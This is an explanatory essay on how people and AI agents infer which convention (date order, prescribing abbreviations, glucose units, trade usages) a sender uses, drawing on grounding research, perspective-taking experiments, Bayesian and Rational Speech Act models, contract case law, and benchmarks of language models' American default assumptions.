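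This kind of evidence can mislead. Clark has heard many people with non-local accents complain that locals give them directions meant for strangers, no matter how long they have lived in the area. Evidence also doesn't create common ground if only one person notices it. Sherlock Holmes may identify a shoemaker by the calluses on his thumb, but neither man can treat the shoemaker's trade as shared knowledge unless the shoemaker realises that Holmes has worked it out.

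In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Clark tested how fast strangers recognise each other's local knowledge in conversation. In each of 32 pairs, one person (the director) told the other (the matcher) how to arrange 16 postcards of New York landmarks in a particular order. In some pairs both people were New Yorkers, in some only one was, and in some neither was. Nobody knew beforehand whether their partner was a New Yorker.

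One director named the Citicorp Center and described the building. The matcher then asked about the angle of the picture, which suggested that the name meant nothing to him. Participants could tell New Yorkers from other people 85% of the time after two postcards, using clues like these rather than accents. They then chose names or descriptions to suit their partner, and partners who weren't New Yorkers learned some of the names.

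The 85% is impressive, but the task made ignorance easy to see, because a matcher who had never heard of the Citicorp Center had to ask for help. Miller, by contrast, already has a meaning for OD and would answer as promptly as any British doctor. People in conversation are therefore likely to notice sooner when one of them doesn't know a convention than when they are using different ones.

People also judge what others know by what they know themselves. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss showed students at Columbia University pictures of 15 public figures and asked how recognisable each would be to other Columbia students. Their estimates were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.95 with actual recognition. 93% of the students could name Woody Allen, and none could name the financier T. Boone Pickens. But the students who could name General Alexander Haig, about half of the group, thought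 he was much more recognisable than the other students did. A doctor who writes OD every day probably also overestimates how many readers give it the same meaning.

### Checking that the other person has understood

In conversation, people can check their common ground instead of relying on a guess. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding. The parties try to reach the point where they mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How much checking this takes depends on what they are doing. Miller can book the patient an appointment without knowing what OD means, but should find out before renewing the prescription.

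Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents some words, and the listener then gives evidence of understanding them. In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" to check the end of his sentence, he says "yeah", and she says "no". He has not succeeded in asking his question until she has made that check.

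Continued attention and acknowledgements such as "uh huh" are the weakest evidence that a listener has understood. If Miller said "okay" to "one drop OD", Hughes would learn only that Miller had heard the words and was satisfied with some interpretation of them. A reply that moves the conversation forward shows more about what that interpretation is. When Groucho Marx says that he wants Chico to meet Mr Jones, Chico asks where he should meet him, which shows that he hasn't understood "meet" as an introduction.

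Repeating the exact words is a good check when the listener only has to get the words right, as with a telephone number. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. If Miller repeated "one drop OD", the two doctors would confirm the letters but still disagree about the meaning. Asking "so just the right eye?" would reveal the difference. People check names in the same way, by offering a second description of the person they think the speaker means.

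Speakers count on these checks, so they put less effort into their wording. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total work both parties do. Saying something imperfect and letting the other person query it often takes less work than composing a perfect sentence. This fails when the other person can't easily reply. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, and the table shows five of them. In 1991, typed chat was called "keyboard teleconferencing".

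| Medium | Parties hear each other | Messages arrive at once | Turns stay in order | Reader can look back | Writer can revise before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Typed chat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email or letter | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Typing requests to an AI agent and waiting for the answers is something like typed chat. An agent that picks up a written request overnight is more like the reader of a letter. It can reread the message, but that won't show which meaning of "OD" Hughes intended.

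Clark and Brennan expect people to take more care when writing letters and emails, because it takes readers so much more effort to correct something than it does listeners. But Hughes can only correct an abbreviation after recognising it as a problem. Mistakes in letters and emails can also spread further before anyone reacts. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people confirm understanding in larger instalments in these media than in speech. A letter might cover ten prescriptions before its reader can respond to the first.

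The audience of a notice or broadcast can't respond, so the writer has to guess what they know. The GPs who received the Sydney discharge letters could at least ring the hospital.

### Starting from one's own point of view

Clark's theory implies that listeners look for a speaker's meaning within common ground. Boaz Keysar and others have argued that listeners often begin with whatever makes sense from their own perspective and use common ground afterwards to correct mistakes.

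Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested this with a grid of 16 slots standing between two people. The director, who was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script, told the addressee which objects to move. Some slots had a cover on the director's side, so only the addressee could see what was in them. In one array, the addressee saw three candles, the smallest in a covered slot. When the director asked for "the small candle", that had to mean the smaller of the two candles both people could see. In a control version, the covered slot held a toy monkey instead.

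The 20 addressees looked at the hidden object an average of 1.01 times when it fitted the instruction and 0.65 times when it didn't. On average, they looked at the hidden candle 584 milliseconds before the correct one. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the trials where it fitted the instruction. They corrected themselves in about a quarter of these cases, and in the rest they picked the object up and moved it. Nobody reached for the hidden object in the control trials.

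Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the addressees had lost track of what the director could see. The 40 participants put the objects into the covered slots themselves, but they still reached for or grabbed the hidden object in 20% of the test trials.

Critics objected to the materials because the hidden candle was the smallest of the three, so it fitted "the small candle" better than the one the director meant. In 2003 Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell used hidden and shared objects that fitted the description equally well. Listeners favoured the shared object from early on, but still paid some attention to the hidden one. Several other eye-tracking studies also found that people take account of the other person's view from the earliest moments, when the egocentric account predicts they will be most self-centred.

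Keysar had already set a stricter standard for such studies in *Unconfounding Common Ground*. To show an effect of common ground, an experiment has to keep the listener's information the same and vary only whether the speaker shares it. Otherwise, a listener who picks the book that both people have just discussed might simply be picking the book mentioned most recently, without considering what the speaker knows. The 2003 experiment seems to come close to this standard, since the listener could see both objects and only one was shared.

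Later models combine the two positions. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, describe a family of models in which listeners consider both points of view at once. In simplified form:

P(object) = w × P(object, given the shared view) + (1 − w) × P(object, given the listener's own view)

A listener with w = 1 considers only what both people can see, and a listener with w = 0 ignores the speaker's position. Earlier work found that weighting the two perspectives about equally fitted the results better than either extreme. With equal weights, a listener who hears "the small candle" at first treats the hidden candle and the shared one as equally likely.

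This formula doesn't explain why the weight changes, for example why people become more self-centred when they have something else to think about. Hawkins and colleagues propose that taking another person's view takes effort, and that people make as much effort as the situation seems to need. The listener can make less effort if the speaker is likely to make more. In their first experiment, speakers who could see that some slots were hidden from them gave more informative descriptions, in case those slots held something similar.

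Their second experiment repeated a 2003 version of Keysar's task with both scripted and unscripted directors. The scripted instructions were less informative than listeners would normally expect from somebody facing covered slots. Listeners made fewer errors over time, as they learned how unhelpful the scripted instructions were. Some of the errors in Keysar's experiments may therefore have come from unhelpful instructions.

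Both sides accept that a listener's own view intrudes. Even Tanenhaus, in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, describes the evidence for such intrusions as striking. These experiments were about objects, not abbreviations, but by analogy Miller would think of "right eye" first even if Miller knew that Hughes was British. Hughes is also less likely to compensate than the directors in the grid task, who could see the covers and knew that something might be behind them. Nothing in front of Hughes indicates that OD has another meaning in Boston.

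### Whether a chatbot can share a convention

Clark has since extended the theory to artificial agents. Chatbots have no childhood, home town or career, which limits the personal common ground they can establish with people. Nobody identifies them as electrical engineers, Lutherans or employees of IBM. Clark concludes that their general knowledge is not organised by community, and that English speakers are the only community an English-speaking chatbot shares with people. A nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can follow talk of leptons, but would not wonder this about another physicist.

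Chatbots' knowledge could be organised by community even though they belong to none. Clark compares a person's communal knowledge to an encyclopedia with chapters for different communities, and a printed encyclopedia can have such chapters without belonging to any community. Language models can generally explain how British and American prescribing abbreviations differ if someone asks, so they can look up a meaning by community. This doesn't show whether they do so when nobody mentions the difference.

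Clark's point about membership is stronger, but an operator can partly meet it. Suppose a Manchester hospital tells an agent in its standing instructions that it works for the eye clinic. This gives the agent and the staff a possible basis for common ground, but the staff also have to know that the agent has this information. If they can't see its instructions, the agent is in the same position as Holmes with the shoemaker. A visible label, such as "Manchester eye clinic assistant", would solve this.

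The basis also has to indicate the same meaning to both sides. It often does for a widely documented abbreviation such as OD, but not for the colour of a wristband in one hospital, where the model has only outside information. That information includes the fact that hospitals have wristband codes, but the model can't work out from the hospital's name what yellow means on that ward.

The same test applies to personal common ground. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may have recorded that Hughes uses OD for "once daily". If Hughes doesn't know that the agent remembers this, Hughes can't rely on the agent to read OD that way. If the agent applies the note to another doctor's message, it is relying on a conversation that doctor wasn't part of.

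A language model doesn't fit neatly into Clark's division between insiders and outsiders, because it often has facts that insiders expect only one another to know. The nearest human parallel in Clark's chapter is a spy who learns as much about Ann as her friend Ben knows, without becoming her friend. A spy can still understand other people's letters. Similarly, an agent that processes notes from Hughes to Shah mainly needs to know how the two of them write, because Hughes was not writing for the agent.

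People who address the agent directly may adapt to the convention they think it uses. A British manager who thinks of chatbots as American might ask one to cancel the booking for 03/04/2027, putting the month first to mean March 4. An agent that knows the manager is British, and so reads the day first, would cancel the April 3 booking instead.

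## How can an agent infer the convention from context?

An agent that receives the British manager's request to cancel the booking for 03/04/2027 can't observe whether the manager put the day or the month first. It can estimate how likely each convention is, though, and work out from that how likely each date is. If t is the term, m is one of its possible meanings and e is the evidence the agent has, then:

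P(m | t, e) = Σ_c P(m | t, c) × P(c | e)

The sum runs over every convention c that the sender might be using. P(c | e) is the probability that the sender is using c, given the evidence e, and P(m | t, c) is the probability that someone who uses c means m by t.

Dates make this easy, because each convention allows only one date. An agent that is 80% sure the manager put the day first should be 80% sure of 3 April. The sum does more work when a convention leaves the term ambiguous. Suppose that Dr Miller in Boston, reading "one drop OD", thinks there is a 90% chance that Dr Hughes kept to British abbreviations and a 10% chance that Hughes switched to American ones. Suppose also that British eye doctors mean "once daily" by OD in 70% of their notes, and American doctors in 2%. The probability of "once daily" is then:

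0.7 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.632

Knowing for certain that Hughes used British abbreviations would raise this only to 70%, so Miller would do better to look for evidence about the dose. In other cases, an agent can act without knowing the sender's convention. For example, the date 04/04/2027 is 4 April whether the sender puts the day or the month first.

The probability of each convention comes from Bayes' rule. With two conventions, A and B, it is easiest to work in odds:

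odds of A to B, given the evidence = odds beforehand × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is 20 times as likely under A as under B multiplies the odds of A by 20, and evidence that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged.

Before considering context, an agent should estimate how often people use each meaning rather than assume that all meanings are equally likely. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "CCS" in medical records, which can mean cubic centimetres or a Canadian Cardiovascular Society score, which grades the chest pain called angina. Fewer than 0.1% of the mentions refer to the score, so the odds against it start at about 1,000 to 1. If the word "angina" were 5,000 times as likely to appear near the score as near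 a volume, finding it would bring the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of the score, a probability of about 83%. An agent that reads only letters from a heart clinic should start with lower odds against the score, since it must be far more common there.

### Which evidence counts most

An explicit statement of the convention is usually the strongest evidence. Few people write "mmol/L" next to a figure in another unit, or head a spreadsheet "dates are day first" and then put the month first. When such statements are wrong, it is often because they were copied. A printed form can keep its old unit after the laboratory has changed units, and a column heading can come from a template that nobody checked.

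The sender's own earlier use of the term comes next, if the agent found out what the sender meant then. It is less reliable if the sender has since moved to another hospital or is writing for a different reader.

Other entries in the same document can be equally good evidence. If a list contains 31/12, at least that entry has the day first. If a document contains three other dates, spread at random over the year, there is about a 6% chance that all three fall on the 12th of the month or earlier and so don't settle the order. With five dates, the chance is 1%. A daily log with entries for 02/04, 03/04 and 04/04 must have the day first, because otherwise the entries would be a month apart. In a document by one author, 31/12 is nearly as good as an explicit statement. This evidence still ranks below the sender's own usage, because a document can have several authors or mix dates that a person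 typed with dates that software inserted.

The sender's institution is weaker evidence, since people carry conventions between institutions, as the nurse with the yellow wristband did.

The agent should consider the plausibility of the result last. Plausibility can settle the question, but the agent has to judge it by what usually happens, and many important instructions concern something unusual. Plausibility also misled the two people who read "MgSo4 2g" as morphine.

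Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the convention. A British letterhead, a British phone number and British spelling might each be 20 times as likely from a British sender, but their combined ratio isn't 8,000, because all three have the same cause.

### A glucose reading of 20

Suppose a patient arrives from another hospital with a chart that gives the latest blood glucose as "20", with no unit. British laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and American ones in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A healthy adult's fasting level is roughly 4 to 6 mmol/L, or 70 to 100 mg/dL. A level of 20 mmol/L is dangerously high, and doctors would normally give insulin to lower it. A level of 20 mg/dL is dangerously low, and the patient needs sugar immediately. Either treatment would make the other condition worse.

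Suppose nine in ten charts that reach this hospital use mmol/L, 1% of such patients have a level that rounds to 20 mmol/L, and 0.1% have one that rounds to 20 mg/dL.

| Unit | Probability beforehand | Probability of a reading of 20 | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mmol/L | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.989 |
| mg/dL | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the two, 0.0091. The agent should be about 99% sure that the unit is mmol/L. In terms of odds, multiplying the prior odds of 9 to 1 by the reading's likelihood ratio of 10 gives 90 to 1.

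These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first. If the hospital received equal numbers of charts in each unit, the same reading would make mmol/L 91% likely. If only one chart in ten used mmol/L, the probability would be 53%.

A reading of "7" is much easier to interpret. Seven mmol/L is an ordinary result, while 7 mg/dL is so low that hardly any patient would have it. If 10% of mmol/L readings and one in 100,000 mg/dL readings are "7", the likelihood ratio is 10,000 in favor of mmol/L. Even where only one chart in ten uses mmol/L, the agent can be 99.9% sure that this one does. A reading of "110" is just as clearly in mg/dL.

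The unit is therefore ambiguous only in a narrow range. Many glucose meters display values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, or from 1.1 to 33.3 mmol/L, so a whole number between 20 and 33 could come from either kind. Every number in that range would be alarming in both units. An agent may have handled hundreds of ordinary readings correctly by relying on plausibility, without ever establishing which unit the other hospital uses. Its record would then be a poor guide to how it will handle a reading of 20.

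More evidence can change the probability a lot. An earlier result of 6.4 in the same chart would make mmol/L almost certain, unless it came from another laboratory. If the patient is sweating and confused, and those signs are 30 times as likely with a glucose of 20 mg/dL as with 20 mmol/L, the odds for mmol/L fall from 90 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. Whether even 99% is enough to give insulin depends on how much harm the wrong treatment would do, which this calculation doesn't include.

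### What the sender could have written instead

The calculation so far ignores how the writer chose to format "20", which is also evidence of the unit. Staff who use mmol/L usually give one decimal place ("20.0"), while those who use mg/dL write whole numbers. If mmol/L users leave off the decimal one time in five, and mg/dL users always write a whole number, the missing decimal reduces the odds for mmol/L from 90:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95%.

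Linguists and psychologists model this kind of reasoning with the Rational Speech Act framework. They begin with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words that would give this listener the right idea without too much effort, and a more sophisticated listener infers from those words what the speaker meant. The original models assumed that speaker and listener share a lexicon, a list of what each expression means.

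Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, dropped that assumption. In their model the listener considers several lexicons, L, each with its own probability. If u is what the speaker said and w is a possible state of the world, then (for a speaker who knows the facts):

P(w | u) ∝ P(w) × Σ_L P(L) × S(u | w, L)

S(u | w, L) is the probability that a speaker with lexicon L would choose u to describe w. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The listener estimates how likely the speaker would have been to say u under each lexicon, then averages these probabilities.

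In one example from Bergen and colleagues, a teacher says that some of the students passed a test. The teacher could also have said "all". The listener starts with three equally likely lexicons, in which "some" means "some and possibly all", "some but not all", or "all". With the settings that Bergen and colleagues use to illustrate the case, their equations make the listener about 70% sure that not everybody passed, but only 47% sure of the most likely lexicon, "some and possibly all". The listener is surer of the message than of what the word means, as with 04/04/2027, which is the same date whether the day or the month comes first.

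The model's basic speaker assumes that the listener uses the same lexicon. This fits a doctor who has never met the other meaning of OD, but not the manager who switches to American dates for a chatbot. The full model adds speakers who allow for the listener's uncertainty. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains how other researchers have applied the same method to words like "heavy", where the listener has to infer the weight at which the word begins to apply. Experimental tests have used ordinary words such as "some", so they are weak evidence about how well anyone infers a unit or an abbreviation.

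### Learning one sender's habits and a whole firm's

An agent that works with the same people for months can learn their conventions. It then has to decide how far something it learned about one person applies to the next. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose a model with two levels. Θ (theta) stands for what people in a community generally mean by their words, and φ_k (phi) for what one particular partner, k, means by them. After a series of exchanges D_k with that partner, the listener updates both:

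P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

The listener has no past exchanges with a stranger, so it relies on the community's habits. As evidence about the partner builds up, that evidence outweighs those habits. What the listener learns about each partner also changes its estimate of the community's habits, but only a little, because any one person may be unusual.

A simplified example shows how slowly an agent should become confident that the next person at a firm writes dates with the day first. Suppose the agent starts out regarding every possible share of day-first writers among the staff as equally likely. If the first n people all put the day first, the probability that the next person does too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 67% after one person, 86% after five and 95% after twenty. By contrast, a single 31/12 nearly settles how the person who wrote it writes dates.

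Hawkins and colleagues compared their model with two simpler ones. In the first, the agent keeps a single set of meanings for everybody. Simulated partners using this model agreed on their labels 99% of the time at first, but only 85% after they changed partners, because they still relied on what the previous partner had meant. In the second, the agent keeps separate meanings for each partner and starts from scratch with every new one.

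They then tested 92 people, recruited online in 23 groups of four. Each participant played with the other three in turn. One player saw which of four abstract figures was the target and described it in a chat box, and the other tried to pick it out. Each pair played 16 rounds, swapping roles every four, and both players saw the correct answer after each round.

Descriptions became shorter as a pair played together and longer again when the players met a new partner. But the opening descriptions were shorter with each successive partner, and the labels used across a group of four grew more alike. Only the two-level model predicted all the changes in length. Agreement within pairs didn't drop detectably when players moved to their second partner, which counts against the single set of meanings. Some of the shortening could be practice at describing the figures, but Hawkins and colleagues reply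 that different groups settled on different labels, which practice alone wouldn't explain.

The players learned after every round what their partner had meant, but many agents get no such feedback. Without it, people can only rely on what they expected beforehand. An agent that processes a hundred of Hughes's notes without being told whether it read them correctly learns little about what Hughes means by OD. If it treats the absence of complaints as confirmation, it may just become more confident in its first guess.

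Habits also change, so Hawkins and colleagues give older exchanges less weight. In several of their simulations, each exchange counted for 80% as much as the next, so one from ten rounds before the latest counted for about a tenth as much. An agent could do the same, and discard more of its record when it learns that the sender has changed jobs. The model can also have levels between the individual and the whole group, which would suit a firm with offices in London and New York better than one estimate for all its staff.

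### How courts decide what a word meant

Judges have had to make the same inference for centuries. In Smith v Wilson (1832), an English court considered the lease of a rabbit warren. The tenant had promised to leave 10,000 rabbits there, for which the landlord would pay £60 per thousand. The court accepted evidence that people in the area counted a thousand rabbits as 100 dozen, or 1,200. The "10,000" in the lease therefore meant 12,000 rabbits, which cost the landlord £600. The same rabbits would have cost £720 if a thousand had meant 1,000.

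Legal sources disagree about whether local custom can change what "thousand" means in a contract. In *Hinton v. Locke* (1843), the New York judge Bronson wrote that it was hard to see using custom this way as anything but a contradiction of what the parties had agreed. According to the contracts handbook reproduced in Chest of Books' *Evidence Of Custom And Usage*, evidence of custom explains the language without contradicting it. Courts have nevertheless accepted similar evidence in other trades. *Rastetter v. Reynolds* (1903), an Indiana case, cites a dispute over roofing shingles in which two bundles of a certain size counted as a thousand, however many shingles they held.

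The rabbit example also shows a limit of the formula, which sums only over the conventions the agent has thought of. Few outsiders would consider that "a thousand" could mean 1,200. If the correct convention isn't on the agent's list, more evidence can make it very sure of the wrong one. The two units for glucose are well known, so that list is probably complete. For a ward's wristband colours or a firm's private codes, the agent should keep some probability for a meaning it hasn't considered.

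In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), Judge Friendly had to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract. A Swiss company had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York seller, and the larger birds were old and fit only for stewing. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird for frying or broiling, while the seller argued that it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality.

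The evidence came from every level of the ranking. The contract mentioned government grading, and the government's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The buyer's cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken", supposedly because the German "Huhn" covers both broilers and stewing chicken. But the seller's representative testified that he had asked the buyer's intermediary which kind the buyer wanted and was told any kind. Witnesses from the poultry trade disagreed. One swore that "chicken" meant a broiler but admitted that he wrote "broiler" in his own orders when he wanted one, so Friendly gave that opinion less weight.

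The price supported the seller's case. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds, when young ones cost 35 to 37 cents and old ones 30. On the first contract's 75,000 pounds, the seller would have lost $1,500 to $3,000 by supplying young birds, and the buyer can't have expected that. Friendly ruled for the seller only because the buyer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning and hadn't met it. He did not decide what the buyer had actually intended.

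American commercial law ranks some of this evidence in a fixed order, set out in section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. New York's version, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), applies the order below when the kinds of evidence can't reasonably be reconciled. The examples with dates are not part of the statute.

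| Priority | Evidence | What it covers | Example with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Express terms | What the agreement states | "All dates are day first" |
| 2 | Course of performance | Repeated conduct under the same agreement, which the other party knew about and accepted | Earlier deliveries under this order, all made on the day-first date |
| 3 | Course of dealing | The parties' conduct in previous transactions | Last year's orders from the same customer |
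| 4 | Usage of trade | Regular practice in a place, vocation or trade | British firms put the day first |

This is close to the ranking for agents, and the definition of course of performance adds the useful condition that the other party knew what was being done and had a chance to object. A customer's silence would not meet this condition if the customer never saw which date the agent chose.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, covers plausibility, which the table omits. Courts following it prefer a reasonable reading to an unreasonable one. In one example, a licence to make pipes sets a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet for up to 5 million feet a year, and 30 cents "for an output of over" that amount. Under a literal reading, a maker of 6 million feet would pay $1,800, less than the $2,000 owed by a maker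 of 4 million. The lower rate must therefore apply only to output above 5 million feet.

One kind of evidence can displace another. Suppose a lease says the landlord pays for a restaurant's electricity and the tenant pays for "gas or fuel" used in cooking. In ordinary English, fuel doesn't include electricity, so the landlord pays to run an electric cooker. If the local restaurant trade counts electricity as fuel, the tenant may have to pay. But suppose the lease also requires a tenant who installs a new electric range to fit a separate meter and pay for what the range uses. That clause would be pointless if "fuel" already covered electricity, so the local usage doesn't apply.

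When the evidence shows that the two parties meant different things, Section 201 of the Restatement favours a party who had no reason to know the other's meaning, if the other had reason to know theirs. Suppose a factory in Leeds orders 1,000 gallons of solvent from a supplier in Texas. The factory's staff know that American gallons are smaller, and the supplier has never sold abroad. The supplier's meaning prevails, so the factory gets 3,785 litres instead of the 4,546 it wanted. If both parties had reason to know the other's meaning, or neither did, neither is bound by the other's meaning and there may be no contract.

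This rule would seldom help an AI agent. A language model's training data generally includes both readings, so by analogy the model has reason to know of the other reading, while the person giving the instruction often does not.

### Acting before anyone can check

Courts interpret contracts after something has gone wrong, to decide who bears the loss. By then both sides have had months to find documents and question witnesses. The court must reach a decision even when the evidence is poor, so it needs a burden of proof. An agent has no good equivalent. If it acts on its default reading unless somebody proves otherwise, a sender who doesn't know the instruction is ambiguous won't offer that proof.

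A court's goal also differs slightly from an agent's, which is to do what the user meant. Judge Friendly quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that a contract depends on the parties having said the same thing, whether or not they meant the same thing. A seller can therefore win by showing that its reading was reasonable. But an agent that buys stewing hens for somebody who wanted broilers has failed at the task, however reasonable its reading was. Damages can compensate a buyer for the wrong chicken, but they can't make up for giving insulin to a patient whose glucose was already too low.

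Unlike the court, the agent can still ask what the instruction means. In the chicken case, one of the seller's suppliers received an inquiry for "chickens" and asked whether the seller wanted fowl or frying chickens.

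## Which conventions do language models assume when none is stated?

If an agent finds no clue about which convention applies and doesn't ask, it uses its default reading. A nurse's default comes mostly from the hospitals where the nurse has worked, while a language model's comes from its training text, which covers many countries, some far more than others. Researchers can find out what a model assumes by asking it a question whose answer varies by country and not naming one.

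### Questions that don't name a country

For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions of this kind, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the common format for dates?" Translators put them into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 locales. A locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so Canada counts once for English and once for French. The test, LocQA, has 2,156 locale-specific answers. The 32 models received only the question, so its language was the only clue to the locale.

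Many of the questions ask for facts, such as who the first president was. LocQA therefore mostly shows which country a model assumes, and only indirectly how it would interpret a date or an abbreviation.

Counting American answers would exaggerate the bias, because other countries sometimes share them. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the US, for example. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the coincidences:

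US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share expected from coincidence

The expected share is the fraction of the language's locales whose correct answer matches the American one. For example, if 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales use 911 as their emergency number, a model that answers "911" in Spanish scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on that question, and a model that answers only "112" scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The overall score is averaged across the questions within each language, then across the 11 languages other than English.

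The mean score across the models was 0.24. The US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The table shows how the American answers entered the responses.

| Type | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the model adds the US answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, it lists +82 for Korea, then +1 for the US and Canada | 17.5% |
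| Selection: the model prefers the valid answer that the US shares | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it says 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it says 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Framing: the model explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, it brings in English | 1.4% |

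Intrusion is the largest group and probably the least worrying for an agent. A model that lists several countries' answers will usually include the American one, so it gets a high bias score even when it has recognised the ambiguity. The Korean answer, for example, correctly began by saying that the code depends on the user's location. An agent cancelling a booking has to settle on one date, so selection and erasure, together about 15% of responses, better indicate how often it would act on an American assumption.

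### Large countries and instruction tuning

Models also favour some countries over others that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how often each locale's answers appeared with how often they would appear if the model treated all locales alike. In Spanish, answers for the US, Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than they would under equal treatment, and answers for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. Among English-speaking countries, answers for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were also underrepresented.

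Differences in the number of speakers explain 41% of the variation in countries' scores. A score of 1 means equal treatment, and a country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of people there who speak the language. The models under-represented the Democratic Republic of Congo even though it has tens of millions of French speakers, presumably because much less of the French text online comes from there than from France.

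Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to strengthen the American default. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that the tuned version had a larger US bias in every model family. The differences between locales that share a language tended to shrink after tuning.

Both changes could come from listing more answers. Tuned models gave more valid answers per question, and this increase correlated almost perfectly with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). Some of the extra bias therefore results from counting every response that mentions the American answer.

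Models gave some American answers even when the question named the country, as in "Locale: Mexico", and listing can't explain those. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. As models improve, their random errors seem to decline faster than their American ones.

### What newer models do

The newest models in LocQA, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on English questions that real people had put to chatbots. About 9% of the answers assumed American laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a country. With web search on, the figure was 13%, although search lowered it for Gemini.

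The difference between 50% and 9% doesn't mean that the bias has fallen, because most real questions have the same answer everywhere (one in the collection asks for foods high in protein), which gives a model few chances to get the country wrong. Some of the people asking were also American, so the assumption was correct for them.

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) studied units by showing models a picture and asking for a measurement, such as the temperature on a thermometer. Some versions of the conversation contained hints about the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. The study covered ten countries and mostly small or inexpensive models.

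Without any hints, most models declined to guess the user's country. Those that did guess most often chose the US, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time. The models gave most measurements in metric units, which Americans rarely use, but they usually gave prices in dollars, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always did. Because the models don't follow American conventions consistently, a user who sees one quote prices in dollars still can't tell whether it will interpret "40 degrees" as Celsius or Fahrenheit when no unit is given.

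The frequency of units in web text explains why models assume dollars better than it explains why they assume metric units. In a large collection of text, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, but about 70% of the mentions of speed used imperial units.

The models also failed to use what they had correctly inferred about the user. The best models named the right country about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two, but they chose the right units much less often. In terms of the inference formula, they had a good estimate of P(c | e) but didn't apply it. Telling the larger models to work out the user's background before answering eliminated this difference, and such an instruction is easy to add to an agent's standing instructions.

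### Units, numbers and dates

An earlier study, *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025), found that models often use the units of the country a question is about. It tested seven downloadable models from 2024. They always priced food by the pound in the US and by the kilogram in countries that use kilograms. They gave distances between German, Russian, Chinese or Japanese cities in kilometres, and 73% of distances between American cities in miles. But when asked for a country's economic output per person, they answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time.

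These are sensible choices, but the subject and the sender can belong to different communities. If a French buyer asks about American beef, a model that follows the subject's conventions will quote a price per pound.

Asking for another unit made the answers less accurate. Bui and colleagues scored accuracy as 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram and 29 on prices per pound. Switching from dollars to other currencies cut the large models' scores by 72% on average. They recovered the whole loss when they explained their steps first, but this raised the cost of an answer by about 300%. Many current models reason before answering, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller now, but people who use less common units may still pay for the extra reasoning.

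Translation adds another risk, because a number such as "1.250" needs different punctuation in English and German. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five small open models on 700 samples containing times, dates or numbers, and scored the value and the local format separately. When simply asked to translate, the models averaged 50.3%. The best model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 79%, with 92% for numbers translated into German but 64% for dates translated into English.

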